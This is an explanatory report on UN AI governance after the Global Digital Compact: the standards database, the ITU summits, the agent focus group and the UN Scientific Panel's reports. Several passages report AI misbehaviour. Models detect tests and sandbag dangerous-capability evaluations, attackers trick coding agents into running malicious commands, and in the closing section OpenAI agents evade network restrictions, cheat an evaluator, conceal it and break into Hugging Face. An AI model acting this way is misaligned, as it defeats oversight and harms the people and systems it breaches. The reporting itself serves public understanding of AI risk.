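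ITU probably confused the Compact with the Advisory Body's report, an easy mistake because both appeared in the same week and asked standards bodies to cooperate. The same ITU report more accurately states that ITU, ISO and IEC proposed the joint database of standards in October 2024 "in response to" the Compact.

Governments knew enough about the Advisory Body's recommendations to mention the global fund by name in paragraph 63, and they could have mentioned the exchange too, so timing alone does not explain why they left it out. Because of the omission, the standards bodies decide for themselves what their database contains and whether anyone uses it to look for gaps. A government that wanted the full exchange, with its debates and evaluations, could not cite the Compact as a promise to create it.

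A passage in Objective 3, outside the AI chapter, addresses developers more directly. In it, governments call on technology companies and developers to help write accountability frameworks in which they would "commit to standards as well as auditable public reports". The passage appears among measures against online abuse, so it was probably aimed at social media, but the wording also covers frontier developers. It has been in the text since the zero draft. It remains a request, and it does not specify which standards companies should commit to or who should audit the reports.

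### What became of the seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, but governments committed to creating only the panel and the dialogue. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, after talks led by Spain and Costa Rica, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | What the Compact contains | What followed |
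|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | A commitment to establish it, with no reporting schedule (paragraph 56) | The General Assembly created the panel through resolution 79/325 |
| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | A commitment to start it, with no set frequency (paragraph 56) | The General Assembly created the dialogue through the same resolution |
| 3. AI standards exchange | No exchange, only a call for standards bodies to collaborate (paragraph 58) | Standards bodies began holding summits in 2024 and launched a joint database in 2025 |
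| 4. Capacity development network | No network, but support for partnerships and existing programmes (paragraphs 60 to 62) | The work stayed with existing UN bodies and their partners |
| 5. Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options that take the idea into account (paragraph 63) | The Secretary-General reported on financing options |
| 6. Global AI data framework | No framework for AI data, but a request for a working group on data governance in general (Objective 4) | The working group has until the Assembly's 81st session, which ends in September 2027, to report |
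| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal for a digital technology office (paragraph 72) | The UN has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but no separate AI office |

The seventh recommendation is the easiest to misread, because the UN did get a new office. The co-facilitators recommended in the zero draft that the Assembly set up an office for digital and emerging technology, so it was never meant to deal with AI alone. In June governments were ready to "commit to establishing" a lean version. By July they were only asking the Secretary-General for a proposal, which would build on his technology envoy's existing office.

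At the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), on 7 October, the US representative emphasised that nothing in the Compact mandated a new UN office on AI, and added that his country did not support creating one.

The office that emerged mostly coordinates other parts of the UN. *The Global Digital Compact* (2025), a presentation by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on the Compact's first year, describes a working group of more than 35 UN entities whose terms of reference expire in 2027. The Compact does not give the office, or any other, the job of supporting a standards exchange. *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, found considerable confusion about how the Compact fits with the UN's existing initiatives. A coordinating office might at least reduce that confusion.

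### Which states objected

Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future Highlights* (2024) reports that Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, and that the Assembly held a quick vote before adopting the whole package. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria were on the losing side, and 15 countries abstained, including China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

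The vote must have been on Russia's amendment, although El Litoral, the Argentine newspaper that listed these countries, presented it as a vote on the Pact itself. British and Canadian diplomats told the Assembly in October that it had adopted the documents by consensus. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what countries thought of the AI provisions.

States can also let a UN text pass and then dissociate themselves from it, which means they do not consider it their policy. Russia and Argentina did this with the Compact, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*. In a speech published by Argentina's Foreign Ministry, the foreign minister, Diana Mondino, said that many points in the Pact for the Future and its annexes went against her government's new agenda. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024) noted that dissociating had no immediate legal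 consequences, because the Pact is not binding.

Venezuela went less far, dissociating itself in October from any paragraph that conflicted with its foreign policy without singling out the provisions on AI. Pakistan, speaking for 16 countries including China, Russia, Egypt and Iran, regretted that governments had dropped language on an open and non-discriminatory environment for technology and complained that they had never negotiated the text line by line. None of the 16 rejected the AI panel or the dialogue in that joint statement, and Cuba, one of the group, separately asked for quick progress on the panel and the fund.

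The United States has since moved further from the Compact's foundations. *Data point* (Rosas, 2025), a mailing list post, relays a March 2025 statement in which the United States "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda, the UN's plan for sustainable development. Governments had described the Compact as rooted in that agenda and linked nearly every commitment to one of the agenda's goals. The statement did not withdraw American support from the Compact itself, but the United States now seems less likely to press others to carry it out.

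### When governments will review the Compact

The zero draft provided for a high-level review every two years, starting in the Assembly's 80th session, which opened in September 2025. In May, the co-facilitators cut this to a single meeting in the 81st session, and in June they moved it to the 82nd. The final wording, in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, keeps the 82nd session and does not provide for a second review.

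The Assembly's 82nd session will run from September 2027 to September 2028. A later UN agreement, on the information society, refers to a "2027 high-level meeting" on the Compact, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*. Together, the two texts put the review between September and December 2027, more than three years after the Compact's adoption. Some commentary gives May 2027 as the date, but that falls in the 81st session, and the Assembly would have to change its own decision to meet then.

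The preparations could matter more for AI than the meeting itself. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft of the resolution on the panel and the dialogue. That draft would have put the review's co-facilitators in charge of intergovernmental negotiations on AI governance. Governments that regretted losing the exchange or the work on safety standards could raise these proposals again in such negotiations, though many of the states that left them out in 2024 would also be taking part.

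## The joint standards database and the standards summits

Governments left the standards exchange out of the Compact they adopted in September 2024, but a month later ITU, ISO and IEC proposed a similarly named AI Standards Exchange Database at their AI standards summit in New Delhi. The three organisations built the database, and ITU put it online in July 2025. It is a searchable catalogue of AI standards and related documents and covers part of what the Advisory Body wanted from a register. A second summit, in Seoul in December 2025, produced a joint statement on how the three organisations intend to work.

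### How the database works

ITU runs the database under World Standards Cooperation, its partnership with ISO and IEC. The database's other partners are IEEE, the AI Standards Hub and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core technical standards. According to ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions*, the first entries came from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the IETF, and other standards bodies can apply to join through an online form.

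Each contributing body appoints a "focal point", who collects information from the body's technical groups and enters it in the database. The standards bodies are responsible for this information, according to an official FAQ quoted by infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians. ITU gives each focal point access to add and change entries, so ITU does not have to follow the work of hundreds of committees. But because each body classifies its own documents, two focal points could easily label similar standards differently.

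ITU describes each database entry as having three groups of fields. The table shows roughly how they would apply to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for organisations that provide or use AI.

| Group of fields | What the focal point enters | How ISO/IEC 42001 would fit |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Title, standards body, technical committee, abstract, type of publication, date, status and web address | An international standard from the joint subcommittee SC 42, published in 2023 and in force |
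| AI use | Industry, the human activity that the AI system automates, application area and any use cases | Hard to fill in, because the standard applies to organisations in any industry |
| Other attributes | Whether the publication is open source, and the address of any code | No code, because the standard consists of requirements for management |

The database classifies each publication as an international standard, a national standard, a technical report, a technical specification, a technical paper, a guide or "other", and it includes drafts. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards in June 2024, and the database opened thirteen months later with more than 700 entries. The higher number reflects the database's broader coverage, not nearly 600 new standards. The Advisory Body counted formal standards from four organisations, while the database includes drafts, documents from the IETF,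 and technical reports, which usually provide information without setting requirements.

By June 2026 the total had passed 870, according to the home page of ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. That was about a quarter more than a year earlier. Some of the additions may be older documents that a focal point had only recently entered, so the increase is weak evidence that standards bodies are working faster.

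Each entry in the database links to a page where the user can download the standard or find out how to buy it. The database does not hold the documents. ITU and the IETF give most of their standards away, but ISO and IEC would presumably not have joined a project that published theirs for free. Linking also sends users to the publisher's current edition.

The database is clearly useful for simple searches. At the launch, Bilel Jamoussi, a senior ITU official, demonstrated it with a search for AI in health. He pointed out the filters for international standards and human activity, then opened IEEE's results and found three standards, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Without the database, a health ministry official would have to search several websites, each with its own categories.

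A Coordination Committee, which ITU was still setting up in July 2025, is supposed to oversee the database. ITU describes its job as governance, updating content, choosing fields and keeping contributions coming. Its members are representatives of the contributing standards bodies, which makes sense for maintaining a catalogue. However, the plan gives no seats of their own to the companies, civil society groups and scientists that the Advisory Body wanted in the exchange.

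### What the database leaves out

The exchange was meant to register definitions and standards, host debate about them and identify missing ones. The database does only part of the first task. It has no field for definitions, so a user comparing how standards define "safety" can search for the word but must then open each document, and may have to pay for it. Focal points could easily add links to ISO and IEC's online databases of terms, which would let users compare definitions for free.

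The Advisory Body was especially interested in standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, but these are hard to identify in the database. Its publication types describe a document's formal status rather than its content, so a vocabulary and a test method can both be listed as "international standards". Users have to tell them apart by title and abstract.

The AI Standards Hub is a better place to start than the UN-linked database for someone looking for a test method. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, runs the Hub with the United Kingdom's national standards body and its national measurement laboratory. Users can filter standards by topic, such as bias and discrimination, and by whether they cover terminology, processes, performance requirements or measurement requirements. They can also separate standards written entirely for AI from those that are only relevant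 to it. Paul Gaskell, a British official who spoke at the launch, presented the Hub and the database as complementary.

The OECD runs a different kind of catalogue, of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. It includes software, procedures and ways to measure a system's performance, many of which did not come from a standards body. It is a better place to look for recent methods, since a researcher can publish a tool without waiting for a committee to approve it. But a listing does not mean that countries or companies have agreed to use the method, and agreement is the main thing a standard adds.

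The AI Standards Hub lets users follow a standard and post replies, but a batch of entries it last updated in April 2025 had no replies and no followers. This is a small sample, but it suggests that providing a website for discussion is not enough to get experts debating a standard there, and they mostly argue in the committees, where they can change the text.

ITU has used the name "International AI Standards Exchange" for both the database and an event. The event, which ITU organised with ISO and IEC, was a day of talks on 11 July 2025 at AI for Good, ITU's annual summit in Geneva. It included the launch of the database, which was scheduled to last 40 minutes, with a demonstration and six speakers. That is too short to compare competing standards in any detail.

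One speaker, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said that the large number of standards often confused governments and industries. He said that some standards might overlap or be unfit for purpose, but added that he was not saying they were. He wanted standards bodies to meet regularly to discuss how people were using standards, take in feedback and reduce overlap. He also thought the usual process for writing standards was unsuited to AI.

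On the day ITU launched the database, Gill said there was still a need for something close to the debate that the Advisory Body had proposed. According to Digital Watch, the speakers agreed that closer cooperation was needed but did little to work out how to reduce overlap. ISO, IEC and ITU have a group that coordinates their work programmes and could take this on, but it consists of the same three organisations whose standards overlap.

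The database also does not publish gaps in the standards. Its home page lists three components: the catalogue, news about standards and access to training courses. A user can search for gaps, but an empty result may mean that no standard exists on the subject, that the responsible body has not joined the database, or that its focal point used a different label. The exchange was supposed to determine which of these was true and tell the standards bodies when a standard was missing.

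The organisations have worked together more closely on at least one subject, the authenticity of digital media. The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, which includes ISO, IEC, ITU and other groups, promotes standards for detecting deepfakes and verifying where images, audio and video came from. It published documents on standards and policy at the same Geneva summit. A similar group could look at tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models, if developers and government safety institutes sent experts.

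### A search for tests of dangerous abilities

Suppose an official wants an agreed method for testing whether a general-purpose model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. She opens the database and first filters by industry, but a general-purpose model does not belong to any one industry. Health is probably the closest category to biology, though its entries are likely to concern systems such as diagnostic software.

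The filter for human activity is no better. It records which activity the AI system automates, but the developer wants the model to refuse to help make weapons. The fields for application area and use cases have the same problem, because all three describe an AI system's intended uses and the official is worried about what else it can do. No field records which hazard a standard addresses or whether it covers general-purpose models.

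That leaves keyword search, which can mislead. For example, the AI Standards Hub lists an IEEE recommended practice on "foundation models", the large models that developers use to build many products. The abstract describes a framework for sharing computing resources, data and infrastructure. Someone could follow such a framework without learning anything about whether a model is dangerous.

A search for standards on loss of control would probably go somewhat better. In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. It can help designers plan how a person will intervene in a system or take over from it. Evaluators of a frontier model have the harder task of finding out whether it would try to get around its overseers, perhaps only when it believed nobody was testing it. Checking for a design feature such as an off switch would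 not settle this, so they have to run experiments on the model itself.

The database's categories don't show whether any of the 870 documents contains a suitable test. But developers, safety institutes and academics have published most of their methods for testing dangerous abilities as research papers, software or reports on particular models. The database catalogues standards bodies' publications, so it would not include one of these methods unless a standards body adopted it. For now, the official would probably learn more from the developers' own reports, although these are harder to compare.

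The Coordination Committee could easily fix part of this by adding two fields to the more than a dozen that focal points already fill in: one for the hazard a document addresses and one for whether it contains a test method. An official could then see at once whether standards bodies had anything on biological misuse. If they had nothing, she could show her country's standards organisation that result and ask it to propose the work to SC 42.

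### The New Delhi and Seoul summits

The first International AI Standards Summit took place in New Delhi in October 2024, alongside the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, where governments set the direction of ITU's standards work every four years. ITU hosted the summit with ISO and IEC. The Auditor, a trade publication, reported that Philippe Metzger, who runs IEC, promised "tangible, and concrete outcomes" and presented the summit as a response to the Compact.

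The proposal for a joint database was the clearest outcome, and the organisations delivered the database within nine months. Jamoussi called this a "real fast-track operation", and it was fast for international organisations. The assembly also adopted Resolution 101 on AI, which ITU now cites along with the Compact as a basis for the database. The resolution strengthens the database's position because ITU's staff answer to the member states that adopted it.

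The three organisations announced the Seoul summit that same month. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) describes the summit as a direct response to a UN call for action and notes that the Advisory Body had recommended a standards exchange. The Advisory Body had also suggested that IEEE help lead the first summit, but only ISO, IEC and ITU organised these two. IEEE supplies entries for the database, and its president, Kathleen Kramer, spoke at the launch.

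More than 300 people from 65 countries attended the Seoul summit on 2 and 3 December 2025. The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards hosted it, and the participants came from governments, companies, universities, civil society and UN agencies. The main result was the Seoul Statement, in which, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), the three organisations committed to:

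- incorporate "socio-technical dimensions" when they develop standards
- deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
- strengthen an inclusive community of different groups to develop and apply AI standards
- improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on AI training and skills.

ISO, IEC and ITU issued the statement in their own names, so it commits only those three organisations, not the governments that attended, IEEE or any AI developer. ISO's announcement is timestamped 9 a.m. on the first day, so the organisations must have settled the text before most of the discussions began. They may have consulted people beforehand, but the summit itself can have had little influence on the statement, which was its main product.

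Metzger had said in Geneva that people would judge standards organisations by their real outcomes. The Seoul commitments are hard to judge that way because the published list contains no deadlines or targets. The human rights commitment is the weakest, since almost any workshop or report could count as deepening understanding. The promise to consider socio-technical questions is easier to check, because SC 42 could record which social scientists or rights specialists worked on a draft and what changed because of them.

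The commitment on inclusion at least has a baseline. In July 2025 ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said that a third of SC 42's members came from developing countries. If that share rose, the organisations could claim some progress. But member countries may lack the money to send experts to meetings, so their attendance and the number of proposals they make would be better measures.

Safety gets surprisingly little attention here. ISO's description of the summit's purpose repeats the Compact's call for standards that uphold reliability, sustainability and human rights, but leaves out safety, which the Compact listed first. ANSI's 2024 article had also listed safety first among the summit's aims. The organisations do speak of a "safe and secure" future, and the omission could easily be an accident of drafting. Still, none of the four commitments concerns testing AI models or deciding when one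 is too dangerous to release.

There has been some follow-up to the Seoul summit. Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standardisation bureau, submitted ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) for information to the January 2026 meeting of the group that advises ITU on its standards work. The database's home page now lists training courses, which fits the commitment on skills, although ITU had planned the courses before the summit. Changes in how any of the three organisations writes standards are harder to find, but a year is a short time to expect them.

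ISO, IEC and ITU do not appear to have held a third summit in 2026, although the Advisory Body had proposed an annual one. They announced the Seoul summit almost fourteen months in advance and do not seem to have announced another since. ITU may consider the standards sessions at AI for Good an adequate substitute, since that event is annual and a 2026 ITU briefing still lists the International AI Standards Exchange among its initiatives. However, those sessions compete for attention with the rest of a large technology fair.

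### ITU's work on AI agents

ITU's most relevant new project for frontier models, the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, began at AI for Good in July 2026. It deals with agents, AI systems that plan and act for people with some independence. According to THISDAY's *ITU Set to Build Trust in AI Behaviour, Identity with Global Standards Initiative* (2026), the group wants to preserve meaningful human control when agents carry out financial transactions or operate critical infrastructure.

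When an AI agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person authorised the payment. A digital credential could establish both, as a card and PIN do now. The bank may also want to know whether the agent tends to follow instructions, which a credential cannot show. Amir Banifatemi, one of the group's co-chairs, similarly distinguished identity, which shows who is acting, from trustworthiness, which shows how that actor is likely to behave.

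The group plans to produce common definitions, designs for identity systems, methods for assuring an agent's reliability over its lifetime, and a roadmap for further standards. It also plans security criteria and benchmarks for the "continuous assessment" of agents. Continuous assessment is a good idea because developers often update the model behind an agent and users connect the agent to new tools, which can soon make pre-release tests out of date.

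An ITU focus group explores a subject and passes its results to a study group, in this case Study Group 17, which writes ITU's security standards. The focus group's documents will therefore not be standards, but Study Group 17 can develop Recommendations from them. Its chair, Arnaud Taddei, said that ITU was moving swiftly but taking time to get the foundations right. In July 2026 the focus group was still choosing most of its leadership.

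The project also mainly concerns agents already in use. Its benchmarks could help a bank decide whether to accept an agent, and a developer might use them before release, but they are not designed to determine whether the underlying model is too dangerous to release. Identity systems work best with agents that cooperate. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) links to the outlet's report that OpenAI notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, of activity that had targeted its system over 16,000 times. UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting of such incidents.

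Credentials might have helped UNCTAD's computers turn away an unrecognised agent, but they would not have stopped it from trying, and a capable enough agent might steal a valid credential. The developer would have to prevent the attempt by detecting the behaviour in testing or containing the model while it ran. Mandatory reporting would need a law or a binding agreement, which ITU's focus group cannot provide.

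The Geneva programme also included a workshop on testing on 8 July, though testing was not the week's main theme. The summit began with a round table on how countries at all levels of economic development can create the foundations for trusted AI, and Onoe (2026), in *AI for Good 2026*, wrote that this question drove every conversation there. It is a natural priority for an agency with 194 member states, since people in all of them want to use AI but most have no frontier developer.

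### What governments decided in Doha

ITU's authority to work on AI comes from its member states, which reconsidered it at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026. The main text they reconsidered was *Resolution 214* (2022), which they had adopted at the previous conference, in Bucharest. The resolution deals with AI together with telecommunications and information technology, so it never gave ITU a general mandate to govern AI.

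Before the conference, governments and regional groups submitted six proposals to change the resolution. Five came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, described these five as modest in *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, published by CircleID. The sixth, from the United States, would have prohibited ITU work that supported the governance, regulation or ethics of AI. It would also have removed references to shared concerns and replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

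The United States had helped write the 2022 resolution it now wanted to cut back, which according to Rutkowski combined a proposal by the United States and Canada with one from Europe. By avoiding ethics, the new American wording would also have made it hard for ITU to keep the promise it had made in Seoul less than a year earlier to consider human rights and social questions in its standards. Changing the term "artificial intelligence" would have caused a more basic problem, because existing standards define it and most of the systems they cover are nowhere near superintelligent.

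The conference ended on 27 November with an agreement on AI. Gibson reported that governments decided to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it. They also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" information and communication technologies. Arete News described the result as an expansion of ITU's work on AI. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of the conference's decisions.

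The outcome of the American proposal is not yet public. ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The published priorities on AI do not mention governance, regulation or ethics, which would be consistent with the proposal having succeeded. But they are a short summary, and the full resolution may well contain more.

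The published priorities have little to do with frontier-model safety and do not include testing the models. In a telecommunications agency, "secure" use of AI usually means protecting networks and data from attack, and the passage on standards is about making communications technology work better. Such standards could reduce some harm from frontier models, for example by making it harder for an AI agent to break into a network.

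The decisions give ITU a basis for continuing the database and the work on agents. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the conference set the agency's mandate and work agenda through 2030 and that member states re-elected Onoe to lead its standards work. Funding is less certain. The Secretary-General noted in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, which went to the agency's Council before the conference, that ITU had requested additional funding for its AI activities. The Council controls spending between conferences, so it will have a large say in how much of this work goes ahead.

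## The UN scientific panel on AI

The Advisory Body wanted scientists to meet with the people who write AI standards and tell them what AI systems could do. In August 2025, governments created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but did not connect it to any standards body. The Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on AI agents in September. Both address the testing and control of frontier models much more directly than the standards database does.

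### The mandate in resolution 79/325

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, five months after the first draft. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), tasks the Panel with providing "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year and may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". Its co-chairs present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and can brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

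"Non-prescriptive" means that the Panel can tell governments that developers' tests miss certain dangers, but not that they should pass a law requiring better tests. The Panel is also limited to "existing research", so it has no mandate to run its own experiments on frontier models and no right to demand a developer's data. If a company withholds a worrying test result, the Panel may never learn of it.

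Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI with each revision of the draft. In the second, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), they only recalled that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. In the third, from June, they added that the resolution "does not touch" the military development or use of AI. In the fourth, from July, they limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue "to the non-military domain", and the Assembly adopted that wording.

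The exclusion of the military domain complicates the study of frontier-model safety. The Panel has concluded that it is not allowed to examine the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military domain. It can therefore study whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, but not whether the model would help an army do so, even though many of the same tests would be relevant to both questions.

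Governments also disagreed about how much control they should have over the Panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so this is one side's account. Both groups wanted to protect the experts from large technology companies and to keep UN agencies, which compete for mandates and money, away from the substance of the work.

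The resolution is short and does not explain how the Panel should reach decisions, review drafts or handle members' conflicts of interest. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency". They also provided no new money, so the Secretary-General has to support the Panel "within existing resources". Donors may make voluntary contributions if these are public.

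The Panel may not be permanent. In the last paragraph of the resolution, governments left open whether to continue its terms of reference. They may take up the question when they review the Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session.

### The 40 members and the vote on them

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. Under the resolution, he had to consider expertise, geography and gender. He could not choose UN employees or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation.

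The panel's 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries, according to Mila, a research institute in Quebec. They serve in a personal capacity for three years, until February 2029. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. In March 2026 the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded Mila, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Four of the members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke.

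The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. The United States had allowed the resolution on the panel to pass six months earlier, but this time it asked for a recorded vote, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts* notes. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 group of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held.

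The American delegate told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members. The first objection seems inconsistent with the mandate, which gives the Panel no authority over AI. The complaint about transparency is more reasonable. The selection criteria were public, but governments voted on a single list, so a state that disliked a few names could only accept or oppose the whole list.

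### What remained of the link to standards

The resolution includes only one of the ways the Advisory Body wanted its panel to support standards work, the annual report, and does not connect that report to standards. ISO, IEC and IEEE do not appear in the text, and ITU appears once, because the first Dialogue was to take place alongside its AI for Good summit. The Panel describes its role just as narrowly in the FAQ, saying it will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

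The Panel still has some informal links to standards bodies. ITU has staff in its secretariat, and the Panel "may also consult informally with external experts", who could include members of SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. SC 42 can also use the Panel's reports when it drafts a test method. But it is not required to respond to them, and the Panel does not have to write anything that a standards committee could use.

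The Panel also differs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the Advisory Body had in mind as a model, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Governments help decide which questions the IPCC examines and approve its summaries for policymakers, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel publishes every year without needing government approval, which suits a technology that changes within months. However, governments find it harder to dismiss climate findings after approving a summary of them, and they have no such stake in the AI panel's reports.

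### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting and five days before the first Dialogue. Parts of the report show signs of haste. For instance, the executive summary compares American jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but the body uses 1940. According to a press release, the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

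The Panel divided its findings into seven domains.

| Domain | Examples of findings |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Automated laboratories have produced more than ten times as much data in materials research |
| Economic implications | Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw relative employment fall by about 15%, while Danish studies found almost no effect |
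| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers optimise models for only a small fraction of them |
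| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, and they rarely measure real-world effects |

AI models' scores on hard tests rose quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, the best result went from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it went from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These figures run to spring 2026, and models have improved since.

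The Panel also highlighted how few organisations build these systems. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. As a result, private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model for themselves.

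The central problem in the report is what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it they may be too late to act. For example, studies suggest that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use an engineered pathogen, but the Panel found the extent of the risk poorly understood and would not draw a confident conclusion. It also found little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work.

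### Why the Panel made no recommendations

The General Assembly asked the Panel for non-prescriptive reports, and the Panel describes its job as recording scientific consensus and disagreement so that governments can decide what to do. It hopes that this will make its findings comparable across regions and help them survive changes of government. The Panel also has a practical reason to avoid recommending policy. It depends on the General Assembly, where the United States already opposes it, and advice on a subject such as licensing developers would give other governments a reason to join that opposition.

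In practice, some of the Panel's statements are close to recommendations, whether or not it calls them that. The Panel writes that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that AI agents require "action". It calls a UN platform for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and says that the Secretary-General's proposed global fund for AI "may help" poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* treats the fund as the Panel's "proposed response" to concentrated power and criticises it on that basis.

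### What the report says about testing and standards

The Panel reports that the companies that build frontier models also design most of the safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It writes that without independent assessment of the kind common in medicine and aviation, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some companies hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set these thresholds themselves, and nobody outside the companies applies a standard test to check them.

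Several of the technical problems the report describes would make a standard test hard to write. For example, models can memorise the answers to public tests during training, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions private. Because standards are published, a committee could standardise the procedure and scoring but would have to leave the questions to a trusted laboratory.

Another difficulty is that benchmarks become outdated quickly. Models now get almost perfect scores on many of them, so these benchmarks can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even more capable one. A benchmark that was demanding when a committee began its work might be useless by the time members voted on it.

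The hardest problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested. Such a model could deliberately perform badly on a test for dangerous abilities, whether or not a person told it to. Two laboratories could then follow a standard method perfectly and both wrongly conclude that the model lacks those abilities.

The Panel reviews three responses. Researchers can replace fixed questions with tasks in a realistic computing environment, though these tasks cost more to build. They can study a model's internal workings for signs of deception, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Developers can keep measuring how a system behaves after release, but there is no common standard for doing this while protecting users' privacy, and it is hard to do for models that people download and run themselves.

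The Panel also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, rather than the model alone. That would rule out a single certificate for a frontier model, because the same model might be safe in a customer-service chatbot and dangerous as an agent with access to a company's network.

The Panel writes only briefly about standards themselves. It says AI agents need secure common protocols to communicate and make payments, and finds that tests of agents are poorly standardised and hard to reproduce. It wants evaluation standards to mature "alongside deployment rather than after it". It also thinks rapid international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and between countries.

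The Panel argues that agents need better test standards but does not assign anyone to write them. It lists SC 42 and IEEE among the venues where developers, governments and scientists already talk, and calls them all "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It does not mention the joint standards database.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that AI agents got around restrictions on their network access while OpenAI was training and evaluating them on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. The agents also communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human directed the individual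 steps.

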